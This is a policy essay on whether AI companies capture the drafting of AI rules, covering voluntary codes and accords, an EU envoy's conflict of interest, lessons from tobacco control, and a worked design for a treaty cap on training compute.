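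In Europe, the evidence that companies' role in drafting moves texts in their direction is mixed. The code became weaker on discrimination but retained external evaluation, and nobody has publicly shown that companies weakened an AI standard. There is now a more direct case of company drafting in the United States.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timetable.

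Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly came up with the accord after a conversation at a state dinner the week before. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) broke the story. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said that administration officials and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The company signed the accord, though it had refused to sign the EU code, which independent experts wrote.

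The accord clearly suits the companies, but it is weak evidence of capture under the stricter test. No tougher draft is known, so there is no evidence that the text was weakened. Trump had promised the same day not to "stifle" AI, and his administration might well have produced an equally light text without Zuckerberg. The accord may even have spread one safeguard, the use of outside evaluators, which was the first item in the plan Amodei had published earlier that month.

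Rivalry among the companies did little to make the text stricter. Telecoms companies often block each other's proposals because a standard that helps one can hurt another, but a pact without penalties places little burden on anyone who signs it. Anthropic had the clearest reason to want a stricter accord, because it was asking for legislation, but Amodei signed and, like Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". Microsoft and Amazon sent senior figures to the White House lunch where the companies agreed the accord, but did not sign it. It isn't clear whether they found it too strict, too weak or unnecessary.

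### What later texts borrowed

Voluntary texts on AI have drawn on one another since 2023. In July of that year, seven American companies agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. In October, the G7 governments published a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Most of the companies' commitments have a close counterpart in the code, including those on security testing, watermarks and protection against insiders who might steal a model. Under both texts, developers should report a system's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The White House had said in July that it wanted the commitments to support the G7's work.

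The shared phrase and the stated intention make it fairly clear that the G7 copied from the American commitments. It is less clear whose words these were, because officials negotiated the commitments with the companies and either side could have proposed the phrase. The governments also added actions on personal data and intellectual property, which the companies had not promised to protect.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the White House announcement. One of the commitments was to create or join such a forum, so the government text came first in this case. The forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing risk, which lets its members present a common position before officials start drafting. Nobody appears to have traced a passage from its guidance into a government text.

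The Seoul commitments of May 2024 borrowed their structure, more than their wording, from policies that AI companies had already published. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that linked the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they would need, based on an approach developed with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so four days before the Seoul summit. At the summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would do the same. Each company would set thresholds above which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

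This structure came from companies and a nonprofit, but it included a stronger promise than governments had obtained before. However, nobody could enforce it. When Anthropic dropped its own unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, no authority had the power to object.

Under the AI Act, the drafters of the EU code had to take "international approaches" into account, and the code's safety chapter is structured much like the Seoul commitments.

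| Text | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Testing by outsiders | Legal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | The text sets no threshold | Recommended, alongside internal tests | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, with advice from its government and others where appropriate | Companies consider the results where appropriate | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Each company, which must explain its criteria to the AI Office | Required for the most advanced models, with two exceptions | The AI Office can enforce the law behind the code |

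The later texts were stricter about testing and enforcement, which is evidence against the idea that each text inherits the weaknesses of the one it copies. But companies kept the right to set their own limits on risk. If one company accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model would cause a catastrophe, and another accepted 1 in 1,000, both could honestly report that they had stayed within their limits, although the second had accepted a hundred times the risk. Under an international agreement with the same structure, governments could agree on every procedure without agreeing on how much risk to allow.

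### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact will be a useful test of how far such borrowing goes. Burnham hopes to agree it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the compact's core principle as permanent human control over AI systems. The other themes are disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

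Most of these themes also appear in the G7 code, and both the White House accord and Amodei's plan include independent checks. Almost any proposal for AI safety would cover these themes, so the resemblance doesn't show copying. Liam Byrne, an MP, instead traces the principles to a parliamentary report on AI safety that he and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier. Byrne has a reason to claim credit, but if he is right, the principles reached Burnham through parliament.

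The principles are also too general to favour anyone yet. "Independent checks" could mean inspectors with a legal right of entry or consultants whom the company hires. Companies have most to gain from the drafting that will settle which meaning applies, and that drafting has hardly begun. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes pressure from technology companies as one obstacle to the plan, along with American reservations and Chinese ambitions.

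Britain intends to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations fail or drag on, companies could benefit from the delay even if they drafted none of the rules. The tobacco guidelines warn governments against accepting voluntary codes in place of enforceable law, and the same danger exists when a government postpones its own law to wait for a voluntary international agreement.

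There is good evidence that voluntary texts borrow from earlier texts that companies helped shape. There is no evidence yet about binding limits, because governments have not agreed on any for frontier AI. Any future limits may also draw on other texts. Chesterman cites a UN finding that the seven G7 countries take part in all of the most prominent international initiatives on AI governance, while more than a hundred states take part in none. Those states would have little reason to start from the G7's texts when negotiating a treaty.

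### Company profit and state motives

Governments may leave a weak rule in place because companies persuaded them to, or because it suits the state. Chesterman writes that states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, favours an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation, and links it to the signatories' economic security. The newsletter Moveable Feed reports in *The G20 Bets On Light-Touch AI Rules* (2026) that G20 representatives approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" AI governance that September. Technology executives took part in or around the meeting, but China also supported the guidelines, and probably not to please American companies.

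State and company interests can be almost impossible to separate when a government wants a national champion. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral AI, a French developer advised by a former French digital minister, had lobbied against such duties. The three governments also had their own reasons to want a European competitor to the American companies.

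A government that weakened a rule only for security reasons would probably exempt its armed forces and intelligence agencies and leave duties on commercial products alone. The AI Act's exclusion of systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes fits that description. The disputed changes to the EU code do not, because weaker provisions on copyright, discrimination and energy reporting have no obvious military value.

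A government concerned with security would also impose costs on its own companies. The US government did so in April 2025, when it restricted sales of one of Nvidia's chips to China and Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. That December, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued against the controls, Trump said the company could sell a more powerful chip there if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Security might explain the original restriction, but not why a share of the revenue would make the sale acceptable.

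The best test of why a government rejects a limit on AI is how it responds when a rival offers to accept the same limit. If the United States rejected a limit only because China might ignore it, reliable inspections in China should lead it to accept. If it still refused, or asked for exemptions that mainly helped companies sell products, commercial motives would be a better explanation. Nobody has run this test, because inspectors can't yet verify such a limit reliably. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China, which suggests that even a government opposed to strict domestic rules may cooperate when it sees a danger to itself.

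Governments may still correct weak texts that companies helped draft. The EU gave itself powers to fine AI companies and evaluate their models, and voters can replace a government that refuses to act. Governments are least likely to correct a weak rule when it benefits the state as well as its companies.

### Strict rules that protect incumbents

The argument so far has assumed that companies want weaker rules, but critics of Anthropic often suspect it of wanting stricter ones. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. A limit on the speed of AI development could preserve the current ranking of companies. If the leading company is six months ahead and every company must improve at the same pace, its competitors can never catch up.

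Rules can also come to bind companies their drafters did not have in mind. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the cost of any given AI capability to fall about tenfold within a year. Suppose a rule covers every model above a fixed level of capability, and training such a model costs $500 million today. Training one would cost $50 million after a year and $5 million after two, so a rule written for five large companies would soon cover start-ups too. Large companies might then support the rule because it was expensive to follow.

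Ball prefers to regulate the company instead of the model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly takes this approach by reserving some of its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large company that supports such an exemption for smaller firms is probably not using the rule to keep them out.

Protecting incumbents raises prices and reduces competition, but it doesn't necessarily weaken international restraint. A limit on the pace of AI development might give safety researchers more time even if it kept the leading companies in their current order. Protecting incumbents could weaken restraint indirectly, though, if it discouraged developing countries from joining an agreement. Chesterman notes that many of these countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its misuse. They might refuse to join an agreement that seemed designed to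 protect a few American and Chinese companies.

### When the regulator is the problem

Ball offers a different answer to the fear of capture because he doubts that a single government regulator would do the job well. He argues that it would adapt too slowly and have political weaknesses of its own. Thresholds designed before "reasoning" models arrived, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run, failed to cover some of the most capable systems.

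Under his proposal, a government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join one of them and met its safety standards would receive protection from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and the government could oversee them all.

The proposal has advantages. Private bodies might hire experts more easily than a ministry, and if one used a poor test, the others could try something better. A government would also find it harder to use its control over AI companies for its own political ends. Later that spring, Ball worked on AI policy in the White House, so the idea had an advocate there, though the United States has not adopted it.

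The difficulty is that developers would choose their own regulator. Suppose one body takes 12 weeks to examine a model and refuses one in five, while another takes three weeks and refuses one in fifty. If both offer the same legal protection, a developer in a hurry will choose the second. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they depend on the government being able to recognise lax certifiers and willing to revoke their authority. To do that, the government would need much of the expertise and independence that Ball thinks a central regulator would lack.

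Private certification would also complicate an international agreement, since governments would find it hard to compare their progress if each country had several certifiers using different tests. They could still use the system by agreeing on minimum checks for every certifier and on who may inspect the certifiers. Ball regards international governance as poorly suited to the transition to advanced AI, but without such an agreement, a developer could look for the most lenient certifier in any country.

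## Whether an Article 5.3 for AI would work, and what could be done short of it

Ball would let AI developers choose their own regulator. The opposite approach would copy Article 5.3 and keep AI companies out of AI policy. No government appears to have proposed this, and campaigners have mostly asked for narrower rules.

AI companies are often compared to tobacco companies, as in *'Big AI' is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms* (Robinson, 2026), which reported Birhane and colleagues' study of capture. But many industries lobby in similar ways, so shared techniques don't show that AI needs the same remedy as tobacco. Anna Gilmore, a professor of public health, wants a tobacco-style firewall for fossil fuel companies. She argues that the European Commission made poor decisions during the energy crisis because it asked gas companies to help shape its response. For AI, the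 nearest proposal is Corporate Europe Observatory's request that JTC 21 follow the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission said this would exclude AI providers from the committee.

In a statement quoted by WHO (2025), Philip Morris International objects to its own exclusion but calls protecting policy from vested interests a principle of good governance that is "not unique to tobacco control". If the principle is general, it applies to AI regulators too, though that doesn't settle whether they need to exclude companies to follow it.

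### Do the reasons for excluding tobacco companies apply to AI?

ASH's *Why Do We Treat the Tobacco Industry Differently from Other Industries* describes tobacco as the only legal consumer product that kills people who use it as intended. AI models have large benefits, and few governments want people to stop using them. A company that makes its recruitment tool fairer can sell as many copies as before, so for most AI rules its position is closer to a carmaker's than a cigarette manufacturer's.

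The possible harm from AI may be greater, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but can't opt out of AI's effects on society. This is a good reason to protect AI policy from undue influence, but it doesn't make the companies' interests irreconcilable with the policy.

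AI companies' record is also shorter and more disputed than that of tobacco companies. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, report that tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. When the United States first required a warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single mild line. Weaker federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's internal projections of global warming were between 63 and 83 percent accurate, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

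Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share these motives. Many of the companies have called for transparency and published safety policies, though it is too early to know whether they will live up to them. Two reports about OpenAI give some grounds for suspicion. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking the loss of their shares, a policy it then dropped. Neither case is nearly as serious as hiding proof that a product kills. But the tobacco companies kept their documents secret for more than 40 years, so the lack of similar documents from AI companies is only weak evidence that none exist.

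AI regulators also depend more on the companies they regulate than tobacco regulators do. A government laboratory can test cigarettes bought in a shop, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, major developers' average scores for openness were 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on how they reduce risks and 15 percent on their models' effects on society.

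This dependence is a better reason to make companies disclose information and open their models to outsiders than to let them write the rules. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that disclosure isn't enough, because companies can distort the evidence. They recommend independent checks, along with legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

### When the proposed rule is a ban

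Some frontier AI companies exist mainly to build systems far more capable than today's. Suppose one of them is worth $1 trillion, with $250 billion of that based on the models it already sells and the rest on investors' hopes for much better ones. A safety test that costs $1 billion a year would be a nuisance, but an indefinite ban on more capable models would wipe out three quarters of the company's value, and shareholders would not accept it however it was worded. The company would be in much the same position as a cigarette manufacturer facing a policy that aims for zero smokers.

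There are several objections to this comparison. The company could keep selling its existing models and make them cheaper and more reliable. A ban might also last only until scientists knew how to build such systems safely, which would give the company a reason to pay for safety research. And while a tobacco executive can choose not to smoke, the company's executives could not avoid the danger from an AI system that had escaped human control.

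These objections show that the conflict is less complete than in tobacco, but they don't remove it. A company waiting for a ban to end has a reason to announce too early that it has solved the safety problem. An executive may fear the technology but believe that, because a rival would build it anyway, stopping would cost a fortune and protect nobody. The conflict also varies between companies. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a ban would threaten a smaller share of its business than of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. DuPont could afford to give up CFCs for a similar reason.

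The conflict is therefore close to irreconcilable when governments decide whether to ban something, where to set the limit and when to lift the ban. It is much milder when they decide how to detect violations, because a company that obeys the ban wants its rivals caught. This suggests excluding companies from particular decisions instead of from AI policy as a whole. The two kinds of decision can never be separated perfectly, since a test method can change how strict a limit is, as in the example of the glazed cups.

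### Which tobacco recommendations would transfer?

| Recommendation for tobacco | Does it transfer to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inform people about the harm and the industry's interference | With changes | Officials should know how companies lobby, but information about AI has to cover its benefits and the disagreement over its risks |
| 2. Limit contact and make it transparent | With changes | Regulators need frequent technical contact, but they can publish who attended and what was discussed, leaving out security details |
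| 3. Reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements | With changes | Voluntary testing can give governments access they have no legal power to demand, but it should not replace a law, and companies should not draft the law |
| 4. Avoid conflicts of interest among officials | As it stands | An official with AI shares has the same problem as one with tobacco shares |
| 5. Require accurate information | As it stands | AI regulators depend on companies' information even more than tobacco regulators do |
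| 6. Stop treating "socially responsible" activities as normal | Does not transfer | Company money for safety research can do real good, although recipients should disclose it |
| 7. Give no preferential treatment | Does not transfer | Governments can have good reasons to subsidise AI research or computing |
| 8. Treat state-owned companies like any others | As it stands | A state that profits from AI companies has a conflict of interest of its own |

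Changing the third recommendation carries the most risk. A strict version would stop a government testing institute from examining an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement, which could leave it knowing less than before. But a government that relies on such an agreement may put off passing a law giving it a right to the same access. One answer is to give every voluntary agreement an end date, so that a minister has to explain why there is still no law.

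The sixth shows how far tobacco policy goes. Under a separate set of guidelines, described in Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies from Tobacco*, governments should ban tobacco companies' contributions to "socially responsible causes" as a form of sponsorship. A similar ban for AI would end the company donations of computing time that many university researchers use. A narrower rule would stop companies from funding the organisations that write AI rules or check compliance with them.

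Any such rule also needs to define the AI industry. The Norwegian government's *Who is the tobacco industry* applies the tobacco rules to think tanks, researchers, lawyers and others who work to further the industry's interests. Under a similar definition, Public First Action might count as part of the AI industry because Anthropic helped to fund it, even though it wants stricter rules than many AI companies do. A definition based on who builds and sells frontier models, with disclosure for everyone they fund, would be easier to apply fairly.

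Even a well-written rule might change little, given how unevenly governments have applied Article 5.3. WHO (2026) calls for binding measures that cover the whole of government, but these would be harder to adopt for AI than for tobacco, because ministries of defence, industry and finance have their own reasons to work with AI companies.

### Rules that stop short of exclusion

WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which governments adopted in 2016, bars WHO from engaging with the tobacco and arms industries. WHO can work with other companies after checking their background and assessing the risks, but it must protect the setting of norms and standards from undue influence. If WHO decides that a company has enough influence over a charity or research institute, it treats that organisation as a company.

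The framework's record is hard to judge. WHO's disputed opioid guidelines predate it, so they don't show whether it works. WHO publishes a register of the organisations it works with, but only member states can see its risk assessments, so the public can't tell how carefully it weighs each case. Companies can also donate to the WHO Foundation, a legally separate fundraising body that does not name all its large donors. For AI, the most useful part of the framework is probably the rule about influence, because it depends on who controls an organisation rather than what the organisation calls itself.

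The European Commission's rules for its expert groups, also from 2016, rely mainly on disclosure and balance. Experts who sit in a personal capacity must act independently and declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Companies can also be members, but only under their own names and if they join the EU's lobby register. If applied to a body like JTC 21, these rules would not necessarily exclude companies, but company employees could no longer sit there as independent experts.

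The Commission has already used such a group for AI. In 2018 it appointed 52 experts, including representatives of large companies, to write the ethics guidelines it published in 2019. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later wrote that he had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He said that the chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and others then insisted on dropping "red lines" too. The published guidelines called such uses "critical concerns".

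This is one participant's account, and some members from outside industry also wanted a more positive text. But the account suggests that open membership does little to stop companies from weakening a document when a group works by consensus. The group only gave advice, though, and legislators later banned some of the uses that had worried Metzinger, including certain kinds of social scoring.

No more than two of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI may share a nationality or an affiliation, which prevents one company from filling the panel with its staff. The Commission's groups have no such rule. Members of the UN panel must also disclose their conflicts of interest. The panel is too new to judge firmly, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations with its first output, so readers could not check how it had dealt with any conflicts.

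Publishing the declarations would not be enough either. If a Google DeepMind employee declares the job and then writes the passage on how capable Google's models are, readers know about the conflict, but it can still affect the text. The panel could have somebody else write the passage and let company employees answer questions about it. The draft policy for the UN chemicals panel would go further and require people with a conflict to withdraw from the discussion.

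### The appointment of an EU envoy

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, as its envoy for industrial AI. His case shows that the value of disclosing a conflict of interest depends heavily on what happens afterwards and whether the public can see it.

The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes the post as an unpaid special adviser role that runs until 31 March 2027. Snabe agreed to suspend his seats at Google Cloud and C3.ai, a company that sells AI software. He kept his position at Siemens, which the Commission does not regard as a conflict of interest.

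Four campaign groups disagreed in an open letter, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026). They noted that Siemens had recently lobbied to exempt AI from the AI Act in sectors that already have their own rules. Snabe also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon and Nvidia. The groups calculated from American securities filings that he still owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million. Suspending a board seat would not stop him from gaining more than $400,000 if the share price rose by 10 percent.

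Forty-one members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish the AI envoy's declaration of interests and its own assessment of them (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). A Commission spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but gave no details, citing data protection (Cuomo, 2026, *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special*). The safeguards also cover the period after he leaves the post, when he could return to industry (Agence Europe, 2026, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place to prevent*).

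The Commission had a reasonable case for wanting someone like Snabe. The job is mainly to help European industry use more AI, and he has more than 25 years of experience in information technology. Special advisers also have no power to make decisions. But the Commission has described the job inconsistently. It told journalists that he would work only on innovation and not on legislation or regulation. Its announcement says his role includes helping to ensure "coherence between technological innovation and the EU's legislative framework".

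The European Ombudsman had warned the Commission about this kind of appointment before. In 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber, and in 2016 opened a wider inquiry and inspected the files on the Commission's special advisers. Most of their declarations were little more than lists of posts. The Commission could not explain whether it thought chairing a company's supervisory board carried the same risk as ordinary membership. The Ombudsman also warned that a vague job description makes conflicts of interest difficult or even impossible to identify, and Snabe's covers "the entire industrial AI ecosystem".

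The inquiry into his appointment began on 10 September 2026 with a narrower issue, the Commission's failure to answer a letter campaigners sent in June. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission to correct this. The inquiry now covers the handling of the alleged conflict as well as transparency, according to the case page, European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations and its Rules* (2026). In *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), a campaigner from Corporate Europe Observatory said the appointment "undoubtedly" broke the Commission's ethics rules, though an inquiry alone doesn't establish that.

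Nobody has shown that Snabe's advice moved a policy towards his companies, so this is not a proven case of capture either. But disclosure worked badly, because campaigners had to rely on American filings to learn about the shares of an adviser to the president of the European Commission. The Commission could have published his declaration and its own assessment, listed the subjects on which he must not advise and required him to sell shares in companies that his advice could affect. Some good candidates would refuse such terms, but that is a real but modest drawback for a part-time post that somebody who does not chair a company could also fill.

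### An example: a cap on computing power

Suppose governments agree on a treaty that caps the amount of computing a company may use to train one AI model, with a proposed cap of 10^26 operations. They choose this measure because more computing generally makes a model more capable and large data centres are hard to hide. They now have to set the cap, design the test, inspect data centres and revise the cap over time.

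**Setting the cap.** Companies should give evidence and comment in public, but not draft the text or join national delegations. A company planning a model that needs 9 × 10^25 operations to train would like a cap of 10^26, because the cap would permit its own model and might stop a more ambitious rival's. If the company drafted the text, people outside it might not know why it had chosen that number. Governments should therefore require every developer to report its planned training runs, with penalties for false answers.

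If companies didn't help draft the rules, governments would need experts who can check these reports, and might still set the cap so low that it blocks useful models or so high that it restrains nobody. Shutting companies out completely would make both mistakes more likely. Public comments would catch some errors, but they take time and companies could send thousands of pages, so the negotiators should set a page limit.

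Somebody has to decide which operations count toward the cap. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's main training run and another 5 × 10^25 for extra training that improves its reasoning. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 exceeds the cap, but the main run alone does not. Government scientists and independent experts should decide whether to count both stages, after hearing evidence from the companies and publishing a draft for comment.

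Company engineers could still draft the format of the logs that record each training run. They know the machines best, and the format has little effect on how strict the cap is, provided the logs record everything the test needs. Keeping them out of the rest would probably slow the work, and the first version might contain errors that an insider would have avoided. The independent experts could reduce this risk by asking several companies to try the draft test in their own data centres and publishing the results.

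A company must open its data centres to inspectors and answer their questions, but it should have no part in choosing the inspectors or judging their findings. Suppose it trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second but running in practice at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 10^19 useful operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^23 a day, and reach the cap of 10^26 after about 116 days. If the company reported that the chips had run at only 30 percent, the run would appear to have used 7.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter less than the cap. Inspectors would need their own measurements, perhaps of electricity use, to detect the false report.

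The main drawbacks are the expense and the risk to trade secrets. If 200 inspectors cost $500,000 a year each, including equipment, the total would be $100 million a year. A levy on developers could cover it, as long as the money went to the inspectorate and no company could withhold payment after an unwelcome finding. Inspectors would see trade secrets, so they should not be allowed to work for a competitor for some time afterwards. Before a report is published, the company should be able to correct factual errors and ask for secrets to be removed, but not to change the report's conclusion.

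A fixed cap on computing power will weaken as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by three quarters each year. After two years, a company could use 10^26 operations to build a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10^27 when the treaty began. To keep the same limit on capability, governments would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10^24. Bommasani and colleagues recommend being able to replace the measure as well as the number, since computing power may stop being a good guide to what a model can do.

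Companies should report on how quickly their methods improve and comment on proposed changes, but they should have no vote and no seat on the body that proposes them. They will know about improvements first, and each has a reason to play them down. Revisions should not need consensus, because a few governments could then block them, as they have blocked the listing of chrysotile. The treaty could instead lower the cap by a fixed amount every year unless three quarters of the parties voted to stop it. The drawback is that the cap would keep falling even if progress slowed, and it might block harmless models until enough governments agreed to change it.
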